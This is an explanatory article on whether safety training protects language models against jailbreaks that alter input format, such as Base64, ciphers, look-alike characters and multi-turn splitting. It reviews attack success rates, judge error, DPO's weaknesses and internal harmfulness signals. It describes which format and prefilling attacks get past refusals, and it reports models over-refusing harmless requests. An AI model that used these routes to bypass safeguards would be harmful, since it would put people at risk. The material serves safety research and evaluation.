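# Does safety training protect language models against attacks on input format?

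## How safety training works and what counts as an attack on format

A large language model is trained to continue text, and companies that offer one as an assistant train it further to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Most of the harmful requests in this safety training are plain sentences, but users can also write requests as code, tables or ciphers, or split them across messages. Many studies test whether models still refuse harmful requests in these forms.

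A harmless request shows how the form can change while the meaning stays put. Here is one in three versions:

- As a sentence: What is 7 plus 5?
- As a data record: `{"operation": "add", "numbers": [7, 5]}`
- In Base64, a standard code that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols: `V2hhdCBpcyA3IHBsdXMgNT8=`

The right response to all three is 12, although the record contains no request for an answer. A language model works on strings of characters, and these three strings have almost nothing in common.

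### From predicting text to refusing

Software first splits the model's input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually a single token, while a Base64 string breaks into short fragments that mean little on their own. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each next token.

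A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

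That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to requests that developers have collected. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers mask the request so that only the response's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training minimizes. For safety, some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Lambert describes SFT as teaching the model to predict the next token when the preceding text is close to examples from training. If that is right, we should expect the model to have trouble with a request that means the same as a training example but looks nothing like it.

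Preference-based training works on whole responses. It uses judgements that one response is better than another, and the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual recipe into three phases:

1. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model with SFT.
2. The SFT model produces two responses to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a score. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%.
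3. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

RLHF includes the penalty partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Limited coverage is therefore a known problem in RLHF even without an attack.

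Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with these symbols:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response to it and $y_l$ the rejected one.
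- $D$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
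- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on any pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes log 4 (with β set to 1 for easy arithmetic), σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the likelihood of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with most weight on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

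In safety training, $x$ is often a harmful request, $y_w$ a refusal and $y_l$ a response that complies. The data must also include harmless requests with helpful preferred responses, or the model could do well by refusing everything. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) were still uncertain whether DPO or reinforcement learning gives the safer model.

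Every term in the DPO loss depends on some prompt $x$ from the preference dataset $D$. If $D$ contains only plain sentences, the loss does not directly train the model's response to Base64, so any refusal there has to generalise from plain sentences. Researchers call it mismatched generalisation when a model's abilities carry over to an input but its refusals do not. Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than SFT. This is encouraging, but the claim is about domains in general, and a cipher may differ from the training data much more than a new subject does.

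Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. This training is meant to improve a model's abilities, and it could presumably make the model better at reading odd formats without making it more likely to refuse harmful requests written in them.

### How a conversation becomes one string

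A language model receives a conversation as one long string, although the chat window shows separate messages. Converting structured content into a single string is called serialisation, and the chat template is the set of rules for serialising a conversation. As Peláez-González and colleagues describe it, the string begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The user's message follows, then a special delimiter token that signals the model to respond. The response also ends with a delimiter. When the user writes again, the software appends the new message and passes the whole string to the model.

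The model has to learn this layout. Lambert suggests an exercise of fine-tuning a small pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on conversations in a template. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers concisely and stops in the right place. If the safety examples use the same template, the model also learns to refuse within that layout. An input could then differ from the training data in its template, even if every word of the request stays the same.

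How much of the input string an outsider can change depends on their access to the model. Users of a hosted service control the text of their own messages. Vendors hide the system prompt and, according to Peláez-González and colleagues, generally prevent users from writing into the part of the string reserved for the model's output. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can put any token anywhere in the string.

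### Sorting the attacks

An attack that gets past safety training is usually called a jailbreak. *SoK*, a survey of such attacks (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines it as transforming a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The response is judged against the original because the transformed prompt may be unrecognisable.

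An explicit harmful request states in ordinary language what the sender wants. A format attack keeps the meaning of the request but changes its encoding, syntax, layout, division into turns or template. A framing attack changes the story or justification around the request, as role-play and persuasion do. Peláez-González and colleagues make a similar distinction based on why attacks work. They attribute ciphers, translation and words drawn in text characters to mismatched generalisation, and role-play and persuasion to competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless. Strings that a search algorithm finds and appends to a request, often gibberish, fit neither label well. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute these to a third weakness, a lack of robustness to small changes.

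A practical way to tell format from framing is to undo the transformation. If one decodes a Base64 string, the original request comes back with nothing left over. If one extracts the request from a role-play, a character, a setting and a reason to comply remain. Most attacks pass or fail this test cleanly, but some do not:

- **Code.** A request inside a program has a new syntax, but the model usually also gets a new job, such as completing the program. Xu and colleagues file a code attack under "strategy", next to persuasion and role-play, while their ciphers go under "flaw".
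- **Translation.** Both surveys group it with ciphers. Yet a question in Zulu is an ordinary sentence to anybody who speaks Zulu. It is unusual only relative to training data with little Zulu in them.
- **Several turns.** Cutting one sentence into pieces and sending them separately changes only the format. Most multi-turn attacks in the literature build up context step by step until the harmful request seems natural, which is closer to framing. Xu and colleagues give these attacks a class of their own, and the benchmark consortium MLCommons has its own categories again.

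How attacks are sorted can change which model appears safer. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ten models, all of them now old. Across all 13 attacks, GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) produced a harmful response 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). On the only cipher attack, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lower rate, at 9.5% compared with 42.5%. One possible reason is that the older model handled the cipher too badly to produce anything harmful, in which case its low score reflects weak ability and is little evidence about its safety training.

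### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that produce a response judged harmful under a stated rule. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model that misreads a cipher may give an irrelevant, harmless answer, which counts as neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, a model that refused every Base64 string would stop every Base64 attack but would also refuse to decode harmless strings.

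A static attack applies one fixed transformation to every request, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the input in response to the model's replies. When developers have trained a model against some attacks, a test of whether the protection generalises must use a held-out attack type, a class of attack excluded from training.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If an attack succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one success is about 40%. With fifty attempts, it is about 92%. A 5% rate from single attempts and a 40% rate from the best of ten can therefore describe the same weakness, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

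Published papers have made the mistake of comparing attack methods that were given different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one such comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The higher-scoring method got 392 sampled responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the other method got one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try produces at least one success 98% of the time.

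Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the untransformed requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, with increased sampling randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, though under a different judge. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were as mild as asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has little reason to refuse. So when a format attack gets many attempts, it is hard to say how much the format contributed unless the plain request is tested with the same number of attempts.

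The formula also assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of success. If one request in twenty always works and the other nineteen never do, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts do not raise it. Real data fall between these two cases. In a separate experiment on Llama 2 chat models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random, because more requests gained a small chance of success. One therefore cannot reliably convert a rate published for one number of attempts into the rate for another.

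### Who decides that a response is harmful

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Early studies often used a list of refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack. Later studies use trained classifiers or a second language model with written instructions.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. On the first set, of 400 responses, the best judge was JADES, which breaks the request into sub-questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The second set has 330 responses, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 as successes. On this set, about a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge,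 which gives a single overall verdict, were false (64.7% precision). Calculating from the published percentages, we find that it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its total is close to the human count only because these errors partly cancel. Mu is a single independent researcher, both sets are in English, and the first set comes from the paper that introduced JADES, although JADES also ranked first on the second set.

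The choice of judge can change a reported attack success rate by a large relative amount. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to identical responses from two Llama models under an attack that appends optimised gibberish. One annotator's labels put success at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave Llama 3 the higher rate, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, though that gap did not survive correction for multiple tests. A gap of three points between two models could therefore easily come from the judge. Every judge rated a second attack, which edits the model's internal activity, at least 58 points above the first, and a gap that large almost certainly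 does not come from the judge.

Judge error can also differ between formats, which matters more for paired comparisons of the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

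When a judge has a false positive rate of 5.8%, an attack that never works still gets a measured success rate of about 6%. Encoded requests may well produce more garbled or off-topic responses than plain ones, and if the judge labels those as compliance, the encoded version will look more dangerous than it is. Using the same judge for both versions does not solve this, so researchers have to check its errors on each format separately.

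A measured harm rate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent trials without a harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, with at most a 5% chance of error. But even 520 such trials barely help to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. Kaur also points out that a measured rate applies only to the combination of model, elicitation method, scoring rule and sampling that was tested, so 520 refusals of requests in plain sentences put no bound on the rate for the same requests in Base64.

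## Why refusals may fail to carry over to unfamiliar formats

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as two reasons why safety training fails. An attacker can exploit competing objectives by including a harmless-looking instruction, such as one about how the answer must begin, that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. Mismatched generalisation occurs, they argued, because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities in areas where nobody has trained it to refuse.

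Wei and colleagues' best-known example is Base64. The results are now dated, since they come from the spring 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming work, sent them in plain and encoded versions, and labelled the responses by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
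|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the response in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, answered only 3% of the requests when both the request and the response were in Base64. This reflected trouble with Base64 rather than greater safety, since 91% of its responses were unclear and it also failed on a harmless Base64 request. Wei and colleagues concluded that the larger models had learned Base64 from their pretraining text, while their safety training probably contained nothing like it.

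The 34% and 38% results are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered three requests out of 32, compared with one in plain text, and Claude answered none. Another variant, listed as raw Base64, reached 16% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude. The large increase came when the models also had to reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues took this to mean that the words a model has already produced affect whether it refuses. The attack's success therefore depends partly on the output format, and an attack that changes only the input may be much weaker.

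They also could not see the training data of either model, and they described their confirmation of both hypotheses as indirect.

### What the account predicts

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix mismatched generalisation and could make it worse, because a larger model learns to read more formats and refusals may be missing in any of them. If they are right, a given format attack should fail on a weak model, which misreads the input and produces nothing useful, and succeed on a stronger model that can read it. The attack should stop working only once the model's refusals extend to that format. GPT-4 was still at the first stage with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and 62% of its responses were unclear. Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to read it.

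The account is less definite about the effect of adding safety training data. Safety examples in Base64 should help with Base64, but Wei and colleagues saw no guarantee that they would help with anything else. Their evidence came from framing attacks. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. It also refused a harmless request in a role-play setting. But other attacks worked, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. This evidence is only suggestive because nobody outside Anthropic knew what the training contained. Experiments that leave some attack types out of training and then test on them, which a later section covers, are a better test.

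*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Human labellers producing safety data may also be unable to judge an encoded exchange without help.

Evidence against this account would be a model that reads a format well, has had no safety training in that format, and still separates harmful from harmless requests as reliably there as in plain sentences. The lack of safety training is the hardest condition to check, because few developers publish all their training data. The account also needs to be specific enough to test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes mismatched generalisation as overfitting to patterns in the safety data, which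 causes safety mechanisms to fail against unknown attack patterns. On that wording, any new attack that works would confirm the theory, and it would be hard to think of a result that refuted it.

A low attack success rate does not refute this account either, because the account applies only to inputs that a model can read. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five open-weight models on 2,100 prompts. Encoded wrappers and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols, cut harmful compliance almost to zero, but comprehension failures rose sharply. Emoji and invisible characters left comprehension largely intact, and their effect on compliance differed from model to model.

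In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on text in which look-alike characters replace ordinary letters. Refusals of harmful requests did not drop, although a simple reading of Wei and colleagues suggests they should have, since the models could decode 88–98% of the text. The models refused 91–99% of the harmful requests, and Mistral 7B refused far more of them than it did in plain text (91% compared with 38%). However, the models also refused many harmless requests on the same themes. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both kinds, whereas in plain text it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones.

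The same models behaved differently with mathematical bold letters, another set of characters that stand in for the alphabet. Three of the four could read these perfectly. Tülu 3 8B refused only 44% of harmful requests in bold letters, compared with 95% in plain text, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 59%. Mismatched generalisation predicts this drop, although Zhang and colleagues measured only refusals, not how many of the other responses were harmful.

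The account therefore seems right that something fails to carry over, but too narrow about what. Llama 3.1 8B largely stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in both alphabets. With one alphabet it gave blanket refusals, and with the other it refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. It is hard to see how anyone could have used the training data alone to predict which result each alphabet would produce.

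### What the DPO loss does not constrain

Wei and colleagues' explanation is about data, but the loss function may also matter. The DPO loss in the previous section depends only on the difference between how much training has changed the probability of a preferred response and how much it has changed that of a rejected one. A model can therefore reach a low loss while the preferred response, here a refusal, becomes less likely.

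Take one harmful request from the training data, with β = 0.1. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and that of the harmful response by 30. The expression inside σ, usually called the margin, is

$$0.1 \times [(-2) - (-30)] = 2.8,$$

and the loss is −log σ(2.8), or about 0.06. It started at 0.69, so by this measure the model has almost finished learning the pair. But e⁻² is about 0.14, which means the refusal is now roughly a seventh as likely as it was before training.

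The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if both of these responses became less likely, others must have become more likely. Those could be refusals in different words, which would be fine, but they could also be irrelevant text or a harmful response that differs from the one in the training data. The loss on this pair is 0.06 whichever of these became more likely.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, worked out what this means for the updates during training. Write $r(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. Both the upward push on the preferred response $y_w$ and the downward push on the rejected response $y_l$ are multiplied by

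$$w = \frac{r(y_l)^\beta}{r(y_w)^\beta + r(y_l)^\beta}.$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and $w$ is 0.5. In the example above, $r(y_w)^\beta$ is e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and $r(y_l)^\beta$ is e⁻³, or 0.05, so $w$ has fallen to about 0.057. Training has nearly stopped pushing up the refusal's probability, even though that probability is lower than it was at the start.

They also object that DPO doesn't directly penalize responses outside the pair. An update that makes the refusal more likely or the harmful response less likely may also raise the probability of some third response, possibly taking probability away from the refusal. This argument is theoretical, but they also measured the probabilities in trained models. After DPO, refusal tokens that follow a harmful opening were less likely than in the original model.

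Both objections concern unfamiliar responses to familiar requests. With unfamiliar formats, the request itself is missing from the training data, which affects SFT as much as DPO. A flaw in DPO could weaken its refusals in general, making them more likely to fail in an unfamiliar format, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence.

### Repairing the loss

Zhao, Cai and colleagues proposed a replacement, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR). In the notation used so far, its loss is

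$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x \oplus y_{l,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The symbol $x \oplus y_{l,<k}$ stands for the request followed by the first few tokens of a harmful response, with the number of tokens chosen at random. The model thus learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. This part of the loss depends on the probability of the refusal, not on a comparison. In the worked example, if we ignore the harmful opening, this part would have risen by 2 and would still have pushed the refusal's probability up at full strength. The rest of the loss makes the harmful response less likely than it was under the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot".

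They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with each method and attacked them in four ways. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of a harmful response for the model to continue. GCG and AutoDAN are both search methods that look for text to add to a request. The multi-turn attack starts from a harmless subject and escalates. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B:

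| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

DPO clearly protects less well than SFT against prefilling, but about as well against GCG and AutoDAN. The loss explains only part of the prefilling gap, because the SFT in this comparison also used examples with a harmful opening, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that adding such examples made DPO more robust too. These results support the reply that DPO's weaknesses can be fixed with a different loss or better data, at least for attacks that resemble the added examples.

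The multi-turn results are much less encouraging. DPO did not change the rate, and the best of the new losses lowered it by only seven percentage points. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because the refusal training contained no multi-turn data, which is what we would expect from Wei and colleagues' account. DPO does not always generalise worse than SFT, however. On Gemma 2 2B, DPO (44.6%) did better against the multi-turn attack than SFT (50.5%) or DOOR (52.5%), though worse than W-DOOR (34.7%).

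Another comparison suggests that choosing a loss over responses is not the only option. A Llama 3 8B model trained with representation rerouting, which alters the model's internal activity to block harmful output, had a multi-turn rate of 21.3%. Its prefilling rate was 33.8%, higher than for any of the four methods listed after the original model in the table. However, other researchers trained and released that model, so its training data probably differed too.

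None of these attacks puts a request into a cipher or a data record. The multi-turn attack comes closest to an unfamiliar format, but it changes the framing too. So we do not know from this study whether DOOR would help against requests encoded in Base64.

### A small model with known training data

Wei and colleagues could not check what GPT-4's safety data contained. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language and trained a model of about three million parameters on it from scratch, so they knew every example the model had seen.

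An input in this language consists of two task tokens followed by 15–25 text tokens generated by a set of grammar rules. Each task token stands for a fixed substitution that replaces every symbol with another. The correct output is the text after both substitutions. In the English request "design a bicycle", a task token is like the verb "design" and the text is like its object, "a bicycle".

Whether an input counts as unsafe depends on the combination of the task and its object, just as designing a bomb is harmful but designing a bicycle is not. Safety training taught the model to output a special null token, equivalent to a refusal, for unsafe inputs and to carry out the task for safe ones.

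To imitate an unfamiliar format, Jain and colleagues left two of the twelve task tokens out of safety training. The model had already learned both, and each stands for exactly the same substitution as one of the other ten. The model was taught to refuse using only those ten tokens, but an unsafe input with a held-out token means the same as one it has learned to refuse.

The study compared supervised safety fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. The unlearning method rewards the preferred output and penalises the unsafe one. The figures below are for the higher of two learning rates.

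| Method | Null output, ordinary unsafe input | Task accuracy, ordinary unsafe input | Task accuracy, unsafe input with a held-out token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |

The two figures for ordinary unsafe inputs add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same outputs. The change between the last two columns is more informative than any single number. On ordinary unsafe inputs, DPO looks much better than supervised training, but almost all of that advantage disappears with a held-out token. The held-out figure for DPO was 93.6% at the lower learning rate, so lowering the rate did not solve the problem.

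Jain and colleagues then looked at what safety training had changed inside the model. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $a$, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a matrix of weights $W$. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the result becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a.$$

For safe inputs, $\Delta W a$ was close to zero, so the layer behaved almost as before. For unsafe inputs, it was large and nearly at right angles to anything the old weights could produce. The internal activity for safe and unsafe inputs therefore separated into two clusters in the deeper layers.

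Safety training changed little about how the model processed unsafe inputs with a held-out token. Their $\Delta W a$ stayed small, and their internal activity resembled that of safe inputs. The same was true of the other successful attacks in the study. So in this model, safety training added a narrow detector that the held-out tokens did not trigger, and the ability to perform unsafe tasks remained.

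An intervention by Jain and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced $\Delta W$ with $\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased the separation between the clusters, and raising it further made the supervised model more robust to attacks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence than the clusters alone because it shows that changing $\Delta W$ changes the model's behavior.

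This may not apply to large models. The analysis covered only successful attacks, so some resemblance to safe inputs is unsurprising, although attacks using held-out tokens succeeded more than 90% of the time, so few failures were excluded. The artificial language also makes the two formats as separate as possible, since only a held-out token's effect reveals that it is equivalent to a familiar one. A large model that decodes Base64 may represent the text internally much as it represents the plain sentence, and that familiar representation could then trigger a refusal.

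Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But Meta has not released a Llama 2 model with instruction training and no safety training, so the researchers had to compare the chat model with the pretrained one. The difference in weights therefore reflects both instruction training and safety training. The experiments with the artificial language show that refusals can fail to carry over after DPO even when the meaning is identical, but they don't estimate how often this happens in commercial models.

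### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model may comply with an encoded harmful request for at least two reasons. Its internal activity may contain no signal that the request is harmful, or the signal may be present but not lead to a refusal. In the second case, a developer could detect the signal directly and block the response, without having to train refusals in every format.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that whether a model internally represents a request as harmful can differ from whether it refuses. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and recorded internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. At each point they computed the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted.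 Then they checked which average was closer to the activity for the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

At the end of the instruction, the model's internal activity on harmful requests it had wrongly accepted was mostly closer to its activity on other harmful requests. At the end of the template, it was closer to the activity on requests the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activity therefore mainly reflects harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse a few tokens later, at the end of the template.

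To test whether these signals have separate effects, Zhao, Huang and colleagues calculated a direction for each by subtracting one average from the other. They then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, and added each direction to the model's activity while it answered. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the harmfulness direction were just another way to trigger a refusal, it should also have produced "No", so this is fairly strong evidence that the two are different.

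They also found that jailbreaks using optimised suffixes and elaborate prompt templates mostly lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself, but fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests hardly changed it. A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2 7B, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained for this purpose. On prompt-template attacks against the same model, the detector caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

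Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested only framing attacks and optimised strings. They did not test ciphers or structured data, so we cannot assume that the harmfulness signal persists in those formats.

### Whether harm shows up in encoded text

There is some evidence that a model's internal signal of harmfulness survives encoding, provided the model can read the encoded text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on plain text to recognise harmful exchanges about biological and chemical weapons. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with text in five ciphers. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful exchange higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%.

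The probe's AUROC on ciphered text was about 60% with the original model, which could not read the ciphers. After He and colleagues fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers, the AUROC rose to as much as 98.85% without any retraining of the probe, close to the 99.90% for plain text. This suggests that once the model can decode a cipher, it represents harmful content much as it does in plain text. If so, a failure to refuse in a cipher the model can read would more likely come from a weak link between its representation of harm and refusal than from a failure to represent the harm.

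The result does not quite establish this. The probe read whole exchanges, including the model's response, so it may have detected harm in the response rather than in the request. The model also learned these ciphers through dedicated fine-tuning, whereas large models learn Base64 during pretraining, and the two kinds of training could produce different representations. Finally, He and colleagues tested whether the probe could detect harmful content, not whether the model uses that information when deciding to refuse.

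*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the effect of pruning, the removal of selected weights, on responses to 150 harmful requests in Base64. Pruning reduced the share of responses above a harmfulness threshold from 20.9% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5 14B and from 17.8% to 3.1% on Qwen2.5 32B. One interpretation is that harmful responses depend on some of the same weights whether or not the request is encoded. But pruning may also have made the models worse at decoding Base64, which would lower the share too. Testing the models on harmless Base64 requests before and after pruning would separate the two explanations.

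Evidence from a model's internals can also mislead researchers who are looking for a particular explanation. Zhang and colleagues used probes to try to explain why their models stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests written in look-alike characters. They withdrew their explanation and state that they have not established the cause.

Probes and interventions also reveal little about training data. If the internal activity for a Base64 request resembles that for safe text, this fits Wei and colleagues' account but does not show that the safety data lacked Base64. A more decisive experiment would use a model with published safety data and a format that the model can read but the data do not contain. Researchers would measure both signals on plain and encoded versions of the same harmful and harmless requests, then strengthen the harmfulness signal in the encoded ones. If the model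 then refused the harmful requests and still answered the harmless ones, the cause would be a harmfulness signal too weak to trigger refusal. If the signal was already as strong as in plain text, the failure would have to occur between recognising harm and refusing.

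## Experiments that put the same request in different formats

Suppose a model refuses 90% of one set of harmful requests in plain sentences and 60% of another set in JSON, a common format for data records. The format may be responsible, or the JSON requests may be milder. A paired experiment rules out the second explanation by sending every request in both formats, so the subject, the harm and the level of detail stay the same.

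In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, 8 get a harmful response in both formats, 2 only as a sentence, 17 only as JSON and 73 in neither. The success rate is 10% for sentences and 25% for JSON. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the 19 requests whose outcome changed with the format (17 − 2). If instead 20 requests succeeded only as sentences and 20 others only as JSON, the two rates would be equal even though 40 outcomes had changed.

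Some outcomes also change by chance, because models usually sample their output at random. If every request had a 20% chance of success on each try, and each identical prompt were sent twice, 36% of requests would succeed at least once and 32% would succeed exactly once. A paired study therefore needs either repeated trials in each format or differences in outcome that clearly favor one format. It also needs the same number of attempts in each format and a judge that is equally accurate on both.

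### What structural safety generalisation means

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) study inputs that mean the same but differ in structure, such as an English instruction and its Welsh translation. They say a model has structural safety generalisation over these inputs if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the others. To test this, they pair each input in one set with exactly one equally harmful input in another. The model fails if it responds safely to one member of a pair and harmfully to the other.

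Unlike mismatched generalisation, the definition says nothing about training data, so a paired test can establish a failure even when the data are secret.

The definition also tests consistency rather than safety. A model that complies with every harmful request and a model that refuses everything both pass, because neither has any split pairs. A single split pair breaks the guarantee, so hardly any model that samples at random could pass. The share of split pairs, reported with the success rates, is more useful in practice.

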